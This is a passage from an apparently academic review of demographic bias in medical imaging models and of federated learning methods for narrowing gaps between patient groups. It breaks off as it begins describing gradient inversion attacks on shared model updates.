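Much of the evidence that imaging models fail some groups comes from chest X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also trained one on all three combined, then compared underdiagnosis rates between patient groups.

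Only MIMIC-CXR recorded race and insurance. There, the rate was higher for patients who were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

The models missed more disease in these groups but also raised fewer false alarms, as happens when a model scores everyone in a group too low. Differences in disease rates may explain part of this. Few patients under 20 were ill, so a "healthy" label was correct more often for them than for older patients, even though the models were more likely to miss disease in the young patients who had it.

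A shortage of images cannot fully explain the underdiagnosis of female patients, because 48% of the MIMIC-CXR images came from them. In the pooled collection of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients at three institutions, female patients and those under 20 still had the highest underdiagnosis rates. A federation of the same institutions would have had the same images to learn from.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that the labels were less accurate for some groups of patients. The software that extracted diagnoses from clinical reports may have made more mistakes for some groups. Doctors may also have missed more disease in some groups, in which case the models learned to miss it too. Adding hospitals that diagnose patients and extract labels in the same way would only add more of the same errors.

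The NIH collection was an exception, since its model most often missed disease in men and in patients over 80. The result for patients over 80 rests on only 37 test samples, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its institutes study. Still, the groups in which a model most often misses disease can differ between hospitals.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, published a year later, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) described one way such gaps could arise. They trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone, which radiologists had generally thought impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, barely better than guessing. A model that can detect race could use it as a shortcut for predicting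 disease. If diagnoses were recorded less often for one group at the training hospital, the model could give that group's images lower disease scores whatever they showed.

A diagnostic model may be able to detect race without using it to make a diagnosis, and models may not be able to detect race in every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that predicted age and sex from heart ultrasounds across institutions but did much worse at predicting race. Their race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

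Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later connected this ability to unfairness and tested whether a fair model stays fair elsewhere. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, they trained thousands of models on MIMIC-CXR. Models whose internal features contained more information about age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps between groups. Training methods designed to remove these demographic shortcuts narrowed the gaps on new MIMIC-CXR images with little loss of accuracy.

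The improvement often disappeared at other hospitals. The study covered 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient attribute, such as fluid around the lungs and age. In five of them, models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on images from elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. Overall accuracy carried over much better. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model, including one from a federation, is fair to its own patients because it was fair somewhere else.

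A federation can help with this problem by testing models at many hospitals. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes a competition using brain tumour scans, in which one of the two tasks was to build models that perform reliably across clinical sites.

Newer models still have this problem. Vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with their written reports, so they do not need a separate set of diagnostic labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared one such model, CheXzero, with three radiologists in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. The model matched or exceeded the radiologists' accuracy on three findings, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between demographic groups, especially between Black women and white men. The comparison used only 666 CheXpert images. If their racial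 mix matched that of the full collection, about 36 came from Black patients, so the size of the racial gap is uncertain. But on MIMIC-CXR, which has more than 350,000 images, the model also missed disease more often in female, Black and younger adult patients.

### How many federations are real?

In most federated learning studies in health care, researchers divide an existing dataset among simulated hospitals and run the whole federation on their own computers. This lets them easily compare training methods, including methods for improving fairness. But these studies cannot show whether federations reach new patients, because the researchers already had the images.

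*Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 612 articles published up to August 2023 and classed 5.2% of them, about 32, as real-life applications. This is the best available figure for real federations, though the share may have changed since then. A newer review, *AI Privacy and Security in Healthcare* (Dolezel, Lalani and colleagues, 2026), does not update the figure because its 80 studies cover many privacy and security techniques. Only 14 of those studies were set in hospitals.

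"Real" here means that training ran on data held by separate institutions. It does not mean that doctors use the finished model.

### What the largest federations achieved

EXAM and the Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS) are two of the best-documented real federations. Dayan, Roth and Zhong (2021) describe EXAM in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, and Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) describe FeTS in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*. The table also includes a project on newborns, announced in the German research press release *KI in der Kindermedizin* (idw, 2026), and the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of American cancer centres.

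| Project | Sites | Data | Task | Reported gain | Results by patient group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 20 | 16,148 cases | Predict how much oxygen support a patient with COVID-19 symptoms will need | Average AUC of 0.920, against 0.795 for local models | None in the main results |
| FeTS | 71 | 6,314 patients | Outline glioblastoma, a brain cancer, on MRI | Dice scores 16% to 33% higher than a public model's | None in the main results |
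| Newborn X-rays | 30 | Nearly 3,000 X-rays | Locate breathing tubes | Average error of 0.67 cm, against 4.30 cm for models trained on adults | Newborns only, as one group |
| Cancer AI Alliance | 4 at launch | More than 1 million patients | Eight cancer research projects | None at launch | None at launch |

EXAM gives the clearest evidence that small sites benefit. Its model combined a chest X-ray with 19 items from the patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results. At sites with little data, the shared model did better than the local model, as expected, because a small hospital can hardly train a neural network by itself. The shared model also did better than models trained on larger datasets from five sites in the Boston area, which is a more useful comparison because a small hospital's realistic alternative is to use a large hospital's model. At one site where most patients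 had mild illness, the shared model caught more of the few severe cases and raised fewer false alarms.

A Brazilian study of COVID-19 deaths suggests that the gain from federation depends on the type of model. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used records of 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by 0.06 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The large gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Imaging models are neural networks and need a lot of data, so small hospitals have more to gain from federated training.

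The FeTS figures are harder to interpret. Of the 71 FeTS sites, 16 had contributed only to a public dataset, six only tested the finished model, and 49 took part in the training. The reported gains are over a model trained on the public dataset, which had just 231 patients, so they do not show whether a hospital would have done better alone. The nearest comparison is with four large cancer centres that each trained their own model. Those four models combined were not significantly worse than the shared one, but they had all started from the public model and so had already benefited from other hospitals' data. Pati and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for small sites.

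The newborn project can most directly claim to reach a neglected group. Images of children make up only about 1% of public medical datasets, according to idw, and models trained on adults located newborns' breathing tubes more than four centimetres from their true position. The project used nearly 3,000 X-rays from 30 intensive care units in 20 countries, an average of about 100 per unit, which is too few for one unit to train a good model alone. According to the release, the researchers "collected" the X-rays but patient data never left the hospitals, so it is unclear whether training ran at all 30 hospitals or on a collection sorted by hospital.

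The Cancer AI Alliance began in 2024 with Dana-Farber, Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins, and launched its federated platform in October 2025. The launch announcement described planned research and included no accuracy figures, so it is evidence that large centres will join a federation, but not yet evidence that their patients benefit.

European and Canadian networks are also at an early stage. UNICA, a European cancer data network, works with EUCAIM, an earlier European project on cancer images. One of its lead researchers expects patients to notice improvements in two to five years (Pastor, 2026, *Com pot aprendre una IA de les dades de molts hospitals*). Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have used federated training to turn non-CT scans of the head and neck into artificial CT images for planning radiotherapy, a method that idw's *Föderiertes Lernen*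 (2026) reports is feasible. Canada's Digital Health and Discovery Platform is still developing its system, as it explains in *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*.

### Do more hospitals bring in different patients?

FeTS partly tests the claim that larger federations are more diverse. Pati and colleagues first trained a model on 2,471 patients from 35 sites, then another on 6,314 patients from all 71 sites. On scans from hospitals that had not taken part in training, the first model was far better than a model trained on public data, but the second was not significantly better than the first.

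The extra patients may have resembled the earlier ones. But the 35-site model's errors were already within the range of disagreement among experts, so there was little room to improve. The test also used average scores, which could hide a large improvement for a small group of patients.

One small site, Site 48, had 46 patients, and some of its tumour outlines were wrong. The shared model did poorly on that site's scans, but its overall performance hardly suffered. Pati and colleagues present this as robustness to bad data, but unusual, correctly labelled images from a small site might have just as little effect on the model.

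Which hospitals join a federation matters as much as how many join. Suppose four cancer centres each contribute 10,000 patients, and 3% of these patients belong to group Y.

| Federation | All patients | Patients in group Y | Share in group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cancer centres | 40,000 | 1,200 | 3.0% |
| Eight similar centres | 80,000 | 2,400 | 3.0% |
| Four centres and one hospital with 3,000 patients, 40% of them in group Y | 43,000 | 2,400 | 5.6% |

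Either expansion doubles the number of patients in group Y, so more hospitals of the same kind do help. But the single hospital does this with 3,000 extra patients instead of 40,000 and also raises the group's share of the training data.

A federation that spans many countries isn't necessarily diverse, since a country may be represented by a single university hospital in its capital. International federations may also be unable to measure racial gaps. Of the five chest X-ray collections that Yang, Liu and colleagues used, only those from Boston and Stanford recorded race.

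### What it costs to join

Before a hospital could join FeTS, its security officers questioned the organisers and reviewed the software. The hospital then had to name a technical lead, find suitable hardware and test its connection to the aggregator. Its staff converted the scans to a common format, and clinicians prepared tumour outlines following a detailed protocol. In a survey after the project, 88% of the sites that took part in training said they had used a dedicated workstation. Pati and colleagues call the coordination a "huge roadblock" for future projects unless software can automate more of it.

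Other networks require similar work. In UNICA, according to Pastor, each hospital's records must be adapted to a shared data model. In the Canadian system, each institution runs its own computer node and decides on each request to use its data. Every hospital also needs ethics approval, contracts and someone who understands the privacy rules. The Cancer AI Alliance started with about $40 million in funding and technical support from companies, or about $10 million for each centre.

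These requirements are hardest to meet for rural hospitals and for *safety-net hospitals*, which treat many uninsured and Medicaid patients. A large cancer centre has research staff who can spend months on a federation. A small hospital may have no programmers, and the radiologist who would label the images may be the only one on duty.

The main results of EXAM and FeTS do not show how many of their sites were rural or safety-net hospitals. EXAM's model did well at hospitals on the Massachusetts islands of Martha's Vineyard and Nantucket, but those hospitals only tested the model and did not help train it. Small hospitals can benefit this way without the expense of taking part in training, but the model is then not trained on their patients' data.

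FeTS reached beyond wealthy countries. Its author list includes staff from four institutions in Nigeria and others in Egypt, India, Ecuador and Colombia. The World Bank classes all five countries as middle-income, and the list includes no institution in a low-income country.

In *Linking public and private neuroimaging data with decentralized analysis via NeuroFLAME Vaults*, Baker, Panta and colleagues (2026) name unequal access to computing as a barrier to joint brain-imaging research. In their system, a site prepares its dataset once and keeps it available for approved analyses, so staff do not have to coordinate each run with every other site. This saves time on later projects, but someone still has to prepare the data and maintain the computer.

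### Unused images, familiar hospitals

The best argument for federation is that it uses images that would otherwise stay in hospital archives. The public dataset behind FeTS had 231 patients after the organisers removed cases from hospitals that were joining the federation. Those hospitals contributed 6,083 patients. No single hospital could have assembled a comparable collection for a rare cancer or for newborns.

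It is unclear how many of those images could not have been used in research without federation. HIPAA already lets hospitals pool images in several ways, and FeTS itself gathered 332 of its test cases in one place. But federation lets hospitals take part even if they refuse to send their archives elsewhere.

The most serious concern is that the same academic centres keep joining. EXAM grew out of a model built at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Staff from the group's two main hospitals also took part in FeTS, as did staff from Johns Hopkins, a founding member of the Cancer AI Alliance. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Harvard Medical School worked on both FeTS and the newborn project. These institutions have the staff, equipment and grants that federations need.

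Many academic hospitals treat poor patients and patients from minority groups. In MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from an academic hospital in Boston, almost 19% of the images with a recorded race came from Black patients, but only 9% of the images with recorded insurance came from patients on Medicaid. Patients who live far from a city, or whose insurer will not pay for a specialist centre, are less likely to appear in academic hospitals' archives.

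EXAM and FeTS could have addressed this doubt by reporting who the patients at each site were and how well the model worked for each group. Dayan and colleagues suggest that a group rare at one hospital may be common at another, but their main results do not show whether the model improved for such groups.

Future federations could choose hospitals partly for the patients they would add, and pay for equipment and staff at hospitals that cannot afford to join. The Canadian platform plans to let researchers see record counts and date ranges at each hospital before they request access. Counts by age, sex and race would help them find patient groups the federation lacks, although a count of one or two in a small hospital could identify someone.

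## How can federated training narrow gaps between patient groups?

A federation can recruit hospitals that treat more patients from a particular group, but the shared model may still perform badly for those patients. Plain federated averaging minimises the average loss over all images, so any change in the gaps between groups is a side effect. Researchers have tried four main ways to control these gaps: optimising for the worst-off site or group, reweighting the sites, adding a term to the loss that penalises gaps, and giving each group some parameters of its own.

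### Gaps under plain federated averaging

Joining a federation can narrow gaps between groups without any of these changes. *FairMed-FL* (2025) divided two public chest X-ray collections by sex and age to create sites, then compared federated models with models trained on a single site's images. Federation reduced the differences between groups, improved results for the worst-served groups and raised overall performance.

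Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, found that federation can also widen gaps. Most of their tests used US census data, with 51 sites representing the 50 states and Puerto Rico and 1,000 training records at each. They also trained models to predict age from photographs of celebrities, but they used no medical images. Their gap measure, which is zero for a perfectly fair model, is the largest difference between groups in how often the model predicts "yes" for people with the same true outcome.

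| Prediction | Groups | Gap when each site trains alone | Gap with pooled data | Gap with federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income | Race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Age, from photographs | Sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |
| Public health coverage | Race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Public health coverage | Sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment | Race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
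| Employment | Sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

Federated averaging made every model more accurate than separate training did. It narrowed the gap between groups in four of the seven comparisons and widened it in three, although the change for income and race is too small to mean much. Where the gap widened, it was also larger than with pooled training. Federated and pooled training used the same records, so Chang and Shokri attribute the extra gap to federated training itself.

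Chang and Shokri traced how bias spread between sites in the income model, which took a person's sex as an input. Of the model's 1,792 parameters, 104 applied directly to that input. Local training at the most biased sites enlarged these parameters. Averaging passed part of the increase to every other site, and the next round of training started from the averaged model. When Chang and Shokri shrank the 104 parameters to a tenth of their size after training, the gap between the sexes fell from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. When they made the parameters ten times larger, the gap rose to 0.96.

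An X-ray model normally has no input for sex or race, so nobody can repair it by shrinking a known set of parameters. But Gichoya and colleagues showed that such models can detect race from the image, and a biased hospital could in principle strengthen the features that encode it. Chang and Shokri left models without a sensitive input to future work.

Their results are compatible with those of *FairMed-FL* because the effect of joining a federation depends on how fair a site's own model would have been. On the income task, sites whose own models had large gaps received a fairer model from the federation, while sites with small gaps received a less fair one. If the shared model has a gap of 0.10 at every hospital, for example, joining narrows the gap at a hospital whose own model had a gap of 0.20 and widens it at one whose own model had a gap of 0.04. In a federation of these two hospitals,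 the average gap falls from 0.12 to 0.10. With three hospitals at 0.04 and one at 0.20, it rises from 0.08 to 0.10.

Dividing chest X-rays among sites by sex and age is likely to produce many sites that gain from federated training. A site with few images of women will probably train a poor model for women, and almost any partner with more of them will help. The partners' mix of patients also matters. In a study of reward systems for medical federated learning, Pandl, Leiser and colleagues found on several chest X-ray datasets that institutions with data mostly from one subgroup tilt the shared model in that subgroup's favour. To find out whether it would gain, a hospital has to train its own model and compare that model's gaps between patient groups with the shared model's, testing both on its own patients.

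### Training for the worst-off site or group

Papadaki and colleagues' minimax goal, to minimise the largest group loss, becomes practical once each group has a weight that changes during training. Zhang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare*, built a method called FedUFO on this idea. Its goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{g}\lambda_g\, f_g(\theta)$$

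Here $\theta$ is the model, $f_g$ is its average loss for group $g$, and the weights $\lambda_g$ add up to one. The model tries to make the weighted loss small while the weights shift to make it large, which they do by moving towards whichever group has the highest loss. One round works as follows:

1. The aggregator sends out the model and the current weights.
2. Each site trains on its own images. An error on a patient from a heavily weighted group changes the parameters more.
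3. Each site returns its update, together with the loss for each group under the model it received.
4. The aggregator averages the updates and changes the weights.

The new weight of a group is

$$\lambda_g^{\text{new}}=\frac{\lambda_g\,e^{s f_g}}{\sum_h \lambda_h\,e^{s f_h}}$$

where $s$ sets how fast the weights move. If groups X and Y both start at 0.50, with losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and $s$ is 1, then the weight of group Y rises to 0.60 after one round. If the losses stay the same, it reaches 0.69 after two.

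The "groups" in the formula can be patient groups or whole sites. FedUFO can also serve both by randomly using either the site's weight or the patient group's weight at each training step. In one test with simulated hospitals, plain federated averaging was 68.8% accurate at one hospital and 54.3% at another, a wider gap than when each hospital trained alone. FedUFO reduced the gap from 14.5 percentage points to 0.9, which is a gain in fairness between hospitals rather than between patient groups.

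A site can have a high loss because its labels are wrong, not because training neglected it. Site 48 in the FeTS brain tumour federation had some wrong tumour outlines, and the shared model did poorly there. Minimax training over sites would have given Site 48 more and more weight, and the model would have learned its mistakes. FedUFO limits how far these weights can move from their starting values. With a limit of zero, training minimises the ordinary average loss, and with no limit it minimises only the loss of the worst-off group.

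### Reweighting sites by their gaps

FairFed, which Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues published in 2023, leaves each site's training alone and changes only how much its update counts. The aggregator first works out the group gap across the whole federation, $F_{\text{all}}$, such as the difference in detection rates between two groups. Each site works out the same gap among its own patients, $F_k$. The mismatch $\Delta_k=|F_{\text{all}}-F_k|$ then determines the site's new weight:

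$$\omega_k^{\text{new}}=\omega_k-\beta\,(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average mismatch and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The aggregator rescales the weights to add up to one. If a site has patients from only one group, it has no gap to report, so FairFed uses the difference between the site's accuracy and the federation's.

FairFed thus favours sites whose gap is close to the overall gap, so it can reduce the weight of a site where the model is especially unfair. In the three-site federation described at the start, the weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If the overall gap is 0.10 and the sites' own gaps are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.30, then with $\beta$ at 0.3 the new weights are 0.816, 0.172 and 0.012. The small hospital that treats most of group Y loses about three quarters of its weight because its gap is so large.

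Reweighting works better if the sites also reduce bias in their own training. In *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records*, Poulain, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2023) combined a fair aggregation method with *adversarial debiasing*, using health records rather than images. In adversarial debiasing, a second network learns to predict the patient's group from what the main model has computed, while the main model learns to predict the outcome and make the group hard to predict.

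### A penalty for gaps

Another approach puts the gap into the loss itself. In general form, the sites together minimise

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,L_k(w)+\mu\,\Omega(w)$$

The sum is the usual average loss, $\Omega$ measures the gap, and $\mu$ is the weight given to the gap. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.300 and a gap of 0.10, and another has a loss of 0.310 and a gap of 0.02. Training minimizes the total, which is lower for the more accurate model when $\mu = 0.1$ (0.310 against 0.312) and for the fairer one when $\mu = 0.2$ (0.314 against 0.320).

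FlexFair is a penalty method for medical images that lets users choose how to measure the gap between groups. Wei's *Achieving flexible fairness metrics in federated medical imaging* says the options include equal accuracy, equal opportunity and *demographic parity*, which means that the model flags the same share of patients in each group. Demographic parity suits few diagnoses. If 12% of one group and 6% of another have a disease, a model that flags equal shares must miss patients in one group or raise false alarms in the other. FlexFair was fairer and more accurate than earlier methods at outlining polyps, blood vessels in the eye and cervical cancers, and at diagnosing skin disease. The cervical cancer data came from 678 patients at four hospitals.

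It is hard to penalise a gap in detection rates directly, because these rates jump as individual patients cross the cut-off, and gradual training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Developers therefore penalise a stand-in, such as the difference between the groups' average scores. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) warn in *FedFACT* that the stand-in can differ from the real gap, which makes it hard to control how much accuracy the model loses for a given amount of fairness.

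### Separate parameters for each group

The simplest group-specific parameter is a cut-off. If a model scores everyone in group Y 0.1 too low, lowering that group's cut-off by 0.1 compensates without retraining. Corrections made after training are called post-processing. *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (2025) applies them to either the model's outputs or the model itself, and its evaluation includes NIH chest X-rays.

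FairLoRA, which Li and colleagues introduced along with their FairFedMed datasets, puts group-specific parameters inside the network. It starts from CLIP, a general model of images and text, and leaves CLIP's own parameters as they are. A layer of such a network multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, $W_0$. FairLoRA adds a small correction to the table:

$$W=W_0+U\,S_g\,V$$

$V$ picks out a few patterns in the input, $S_g$ holds one strength for each pattern, and $U$ turns the weighted patterns into the layer's output. All groups share $U$ and $V$, which contain the singular vectors, but each group $g$ has its own strengths, or singular values. A pattern might have a strength of 0.3 for Black patients and 0.1 for White patients, so it would count three times as much for a Black patient's scan as for a White patient's.

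During local training, an image from a Black patient adjusts $U$, $V$ and the strengths for Black patients, but no other group's strengths. The aggregator then averages $U$ and $V$ across sites, and averages each group's strengths separately. This suits small groups because the patterns are learned from everyone's images, and only the strengths are specific to the group. One version of FairLoRA used 12 patterns, so each group needed only 12 numbers of its own for each correction.

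The model needs the patient's group to make a diagnosis, but if the group is unknown, FairLoRA can blend the strengths in proportion to each group's share of the patients. In a test on eye scans, this lowered the overall AUC only from 0.833 to 0.828. FairLoRA can't yet adapt to more than one attribute at a time, such as both race and language. It can also give different results for identical scans if the patients' recorded races differ, and a hospital would have to justify this.

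### The FairFedMed benchmark

FairFedMed combines a chest dataset and an eye dataset. The chest part is the two-site set of 20,000 X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with race, age and sex recorded. The eye part comes from 16,681 patients of Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a Boston hospital. The task is to detect glaucoma, which 49% of these patients had. The data for each patient include a flat image of the back of the eye, a three-dimensional scan, and the patient's age, sex, race, ethnicity, preferred language and marital status. Li and colleagues divided the eye patients into three artificial sites with slightly different demographic mixes.

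The benchmark covers six methods. Federated averaging and FedHEAL both train the whole network, but FedHEAL selects which parameter changes to keep, to be fairer when sites' images differ. PromptFL and FedOTP leave the network unchanged and train only the text-like prompts that steer it. ViTAdapter trains small added modules. FairLoRA is the only method of the six designed around patient groups, so the benchmark does not show how it compares with minimax training, FairFed or FlexFair.

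Li and colleagues' preferred fairness measure divides the overall AUC by one plus the sum of the gaps between each group's AUC and the overall AUC, so a model scores well only if it is accurate and the groups' AUCs are close together. On 2D eye images, with patients grouped by race, FairLoRA beat the next-best method by 3.1% on overall AUC and by 2.5% on this measure. It also performed 1% to 3% better when the three sites trained it together than when each trained it alone, including on the AUCs of individual racial groups.

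Results at individual sites are more mixed. The table compares FairLoRA with PromptFL at one simulated site with 2D eye images and at the MIMIC-CXR site. The last row shows the gap in detection rates between racial groups, which equals the gap in underdiagnosis rates.

| Measure | Eye site 3, PromptFL | Eye site 3, FairLoRA | MIMIC-CXR, PromptFL | MIMIC-CXR, FairLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.747 | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.842 |
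| AUC, Asian patients | 0.725 | 0.819 | 0.784 | 0.839 |
| AUC, Black patients | 0.732 | 0.710 | 0.709 | 0.823 |
| AUC, White patients | 0.750 | 0.788 | 0.817 | 0.856 |
| Gap in detection rates (percentage points) | 9.7 | 28.0 | 21.1 | 6.4 |

At the chest site, FairLoRA helped every racial group, Black patients most of all, and cut the detection gap by more than two thirds. At the eye site, it helped Asian and White patients, but the AUC for Black patients was slightly lower and the detection gap was almost three times as large. Li and colleagues acknowledge that prompt-based methods sometimes have smaller detection gaps, but argue that this measure was designed for comparing two groups and is less informative for three. That is a fair point, but missed glaucoma harms patients, and whether a case is missed depends on the cut-off, which the AUC does not reflect.

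On chest X-rays, Li and colleagues compared FairLoRA only with methods that keep most of the network frozen, leaving out federated averaging and FedHEAL. CLIP was trained on everyday pictures, so methods that barely change it are at a disadvantage on X-rays. Some of FairLoRA's lead may therefore come from adapting the network more thoroughly rather than from treating groups separately.

Small groups make some of the eye results unreliable. Only 1.6% of the patients, about 270 people, preferred Spanish. A fifth of the images were set aside for testing, so each site's test set would have had about 18 of these patients, roughly half with glaucoma. Li and colleagues also note that their eye patients came mainly from an affluent urban area.

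### Race and sex together on hip and knee X-rays

Most fairness research looks at one attribute at a time. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026) reviewed 38 studies, of which 22 addressed gaps between patient groups but only four considered how attributes combine. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that underdiagnosis was often worse for patients who belonged to two disadvantaged groups, which suggests that these combinations matter.

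In *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, Alam, Littlefield and colleagues (2026) studied four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Their models outlined bones on X-rays from 761 hip patients and 707 knee patients. All the X-rays came from one research collection, which the researchers divided into simulated sites. They scored the outlines by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's and the expert's outlines divided by the total area the two cover.

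Alam and colleagues' main technique, *balanced curriculum learning*, starts training on a random fifth of the images, balanced across groups, and adds more until it uses them all. The balanced start keeps the majority group from dominating early training, which sets the model's general direction. They combined this with a loss that changes during training and with new aggregation methods based on the overlap score. The best combination had the highest average overlap and the smallest differences between groups. Several federated models matched or beat the best models trained on pooled images.

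One of the study's fairness measures divides the worst-served group's error by the best-served group's. If the overlap is 0.98 for one group and 0.97 for another, the errors are 0.02 and 0.03 and the ratio is 1.5, although both outlines are excellent. The significance tests covered improvements in overlap, not reductions in the gaps between groups. The test set held a fifth of the patients, so about 150 hips represented four groups. The fairness gains are therefore less certain than the gains in accuracy.

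### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

One objection to all these methods is that a gap can close because results get worse for the better-served group. According to *Fairness Without Sacrificing Accuracy in Skin AI*, when developers try to equalise results across groups within one model, results usually improve for underrepresented patients and get slightly worse for the rest. Mir and colleagues also found that methods for closing group gaps sometimes reduced overall accuracy modestly.

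This objection applies most to penalties, because making the model worse for group X lowers $\Omega$ just as surely as making it better for group Y. Under minimax training, harming group X improves the objective only if group Y benefits, but that benefit can be tiny. For example, strict minimax training would select losses of 0.29 for both groups over losses of 0.10 for group X and 0.30 for group Y, nearly tripling group X's loss to reduce group Y's by 0.01. Separate parameters avoid some of this conflict, because changing one group's strengths doesn't change the others', but the groups still share $U$ and $V$. The Black patients at the third eye site did not benefit from having their own strengths.

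It is better to judge a method mainly by each group's results before and after it is applied, and to treat the gap between groups as secondary. For example, AuntMinnieEurope's *Sex disparities in pneumonia AI fairness training works* describes a non-federated pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. The developers retrained it with equal numbers of each sex and adversarial debiasing. Some gaps narrowed and the overall AUC held steady at 0.864, but the detection rate improved more for men than for women, so the gap in underdiagnosis grew. Whether that is a bad outcome for women depends on whether their own detection rate rose, and the gap alone does not show this.

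If different models work best for different patient groups, a hospital could also use the best model for each group. No group would then get a worse model for the sake of equality. The hospital would need enough test patients in each group to know which model is better, and small groups may have too few.

### Fair at each hospital, unfair overall

The other objection is that fairness at every hospital does not guarantee fairness across the federation. *Local fairness* concerns the gap between groups within one hospital, and *global fairness* the gap between groups when all hospitals' patients are pooled. Suppose that hospital A detects disease in 95% of patients who have it and hospital B in 75%, regardless of group, so neither has a local gap. If A's patients with disease include 900 from group X and 100 from group Y, and B's include 100 from X and 900 from Y, then the federation detects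 disease in 93% of group X's cases but only 77% of group Y's.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X detected | 855 of 900 | 75 of 100 | 93% |
| Group Y detected | 95 of 100 | 675 of 900 | 77% |

The global gap is 16 percentage points. Conversely, if one hospital favours group X and another favours group Y by the same amount, the global gap can be zero even though patients at both hospitals receive unequal care.

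FedFACT deals with this by setting separate limits for both kinds of gap. Zhang and colleagues look for the most accurate set of models, one for each site, that satisfies

$$|\text{global gap}|\le \xi^{g}\quad\text{and}\quad|\text{local gap at site }k|\le \xi^{l,k}\ \text{ for every site}$$

Each site's model combines the shared model with a local one. Tighter limits on the local and global gaps between patient groups generally reduce accuracy, and a federation has to decide which limits matter most. The local gap affects a hospital's own patients and will concern its lawyers. The global gap shows whether a group is worse off across the network.

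In the example, if neither hospital has a local gap, the global gap is 0.8 times the difference between the two hospitals' detection rates. It can close only if hospital B's rate catches up with hospital A's or hospital A's rate falls. Group Y therefore needs fairness between hospitals here, although such fairness would not help it if every hospital had the same mix of patients.

Neither limit helps patients in group Y whose doctors missed their disease, because the hospitals count these patients as healthy when measuring the gaps. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi argue more broadly that the field tends to optimise narrow measures, such as equal performance, that are detached from the settings in which people use the models.

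### What the aggregator has to know

The methods also differ in what they require the aggregator to learn about hospitals and their patients.

| Method | What the aggregator uses besides ordinary updates |
|---|---|
| Federated averaging | The number of images at each site |
| Minimax training over sites | Each site's average loss |
| Minimax training over patient groups | The loss for each group, added up over the sites |
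| FairFed | Detection rates by group for the whole federation, and how far each site's gap differs from the overall gap |
| Penalty for local gaps | Nothing, if each site computes the penalty from its own patients |
| Penalty for the global gap | Results for each group, combined over the sites |
| FairLoRA | A separate set of strengths for each group from each site |

Penalising gaps between patient groups within each hospital requires sharing the least information, but it does nothing at a hospital that treats only one group, because there is no gap to penalise. The other fairness methods require hospitals to share some information about groups or sites. In FedUFO, each site sends its own loss for every patient group, although the formula for the group weights uses only each group's total loss across sites.

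These figures can be revealing when a group is small. If a hospital has three patients in group Y, their average loss describes how well the model fits those three people. FairLoRA can also reveal that a site has no patients from a group, because the site has no images with which to change that group's strengths and returns them unchanged. Secure aggregation could hide such details, but an aggregator that sees only sums cannot reweight individual sites by itself.

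## What can a shared model reveal, and about whom?

Some fairness methods give the aggregator statistics about small patient groups, but ordinary updates and the finished model can reveal more. Someone who sees a site's update may be able to rebuild images from it, an attack called reconstruction. Membership inference, which tests whether a given patient's record was in the training data, needs only the finished model, so the risk lasts as long as people use the model.

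### Rebuilding images from updates

If a site takes one training step and reports the result, its update amounts to a *gradient*, a list showing how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error on that batch of images. Gradient inversion works backwards from this list to the images. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe the standard attack as a search:

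$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_{x}\ d\big(\nabla_w L(x,y),\ g\big)$$

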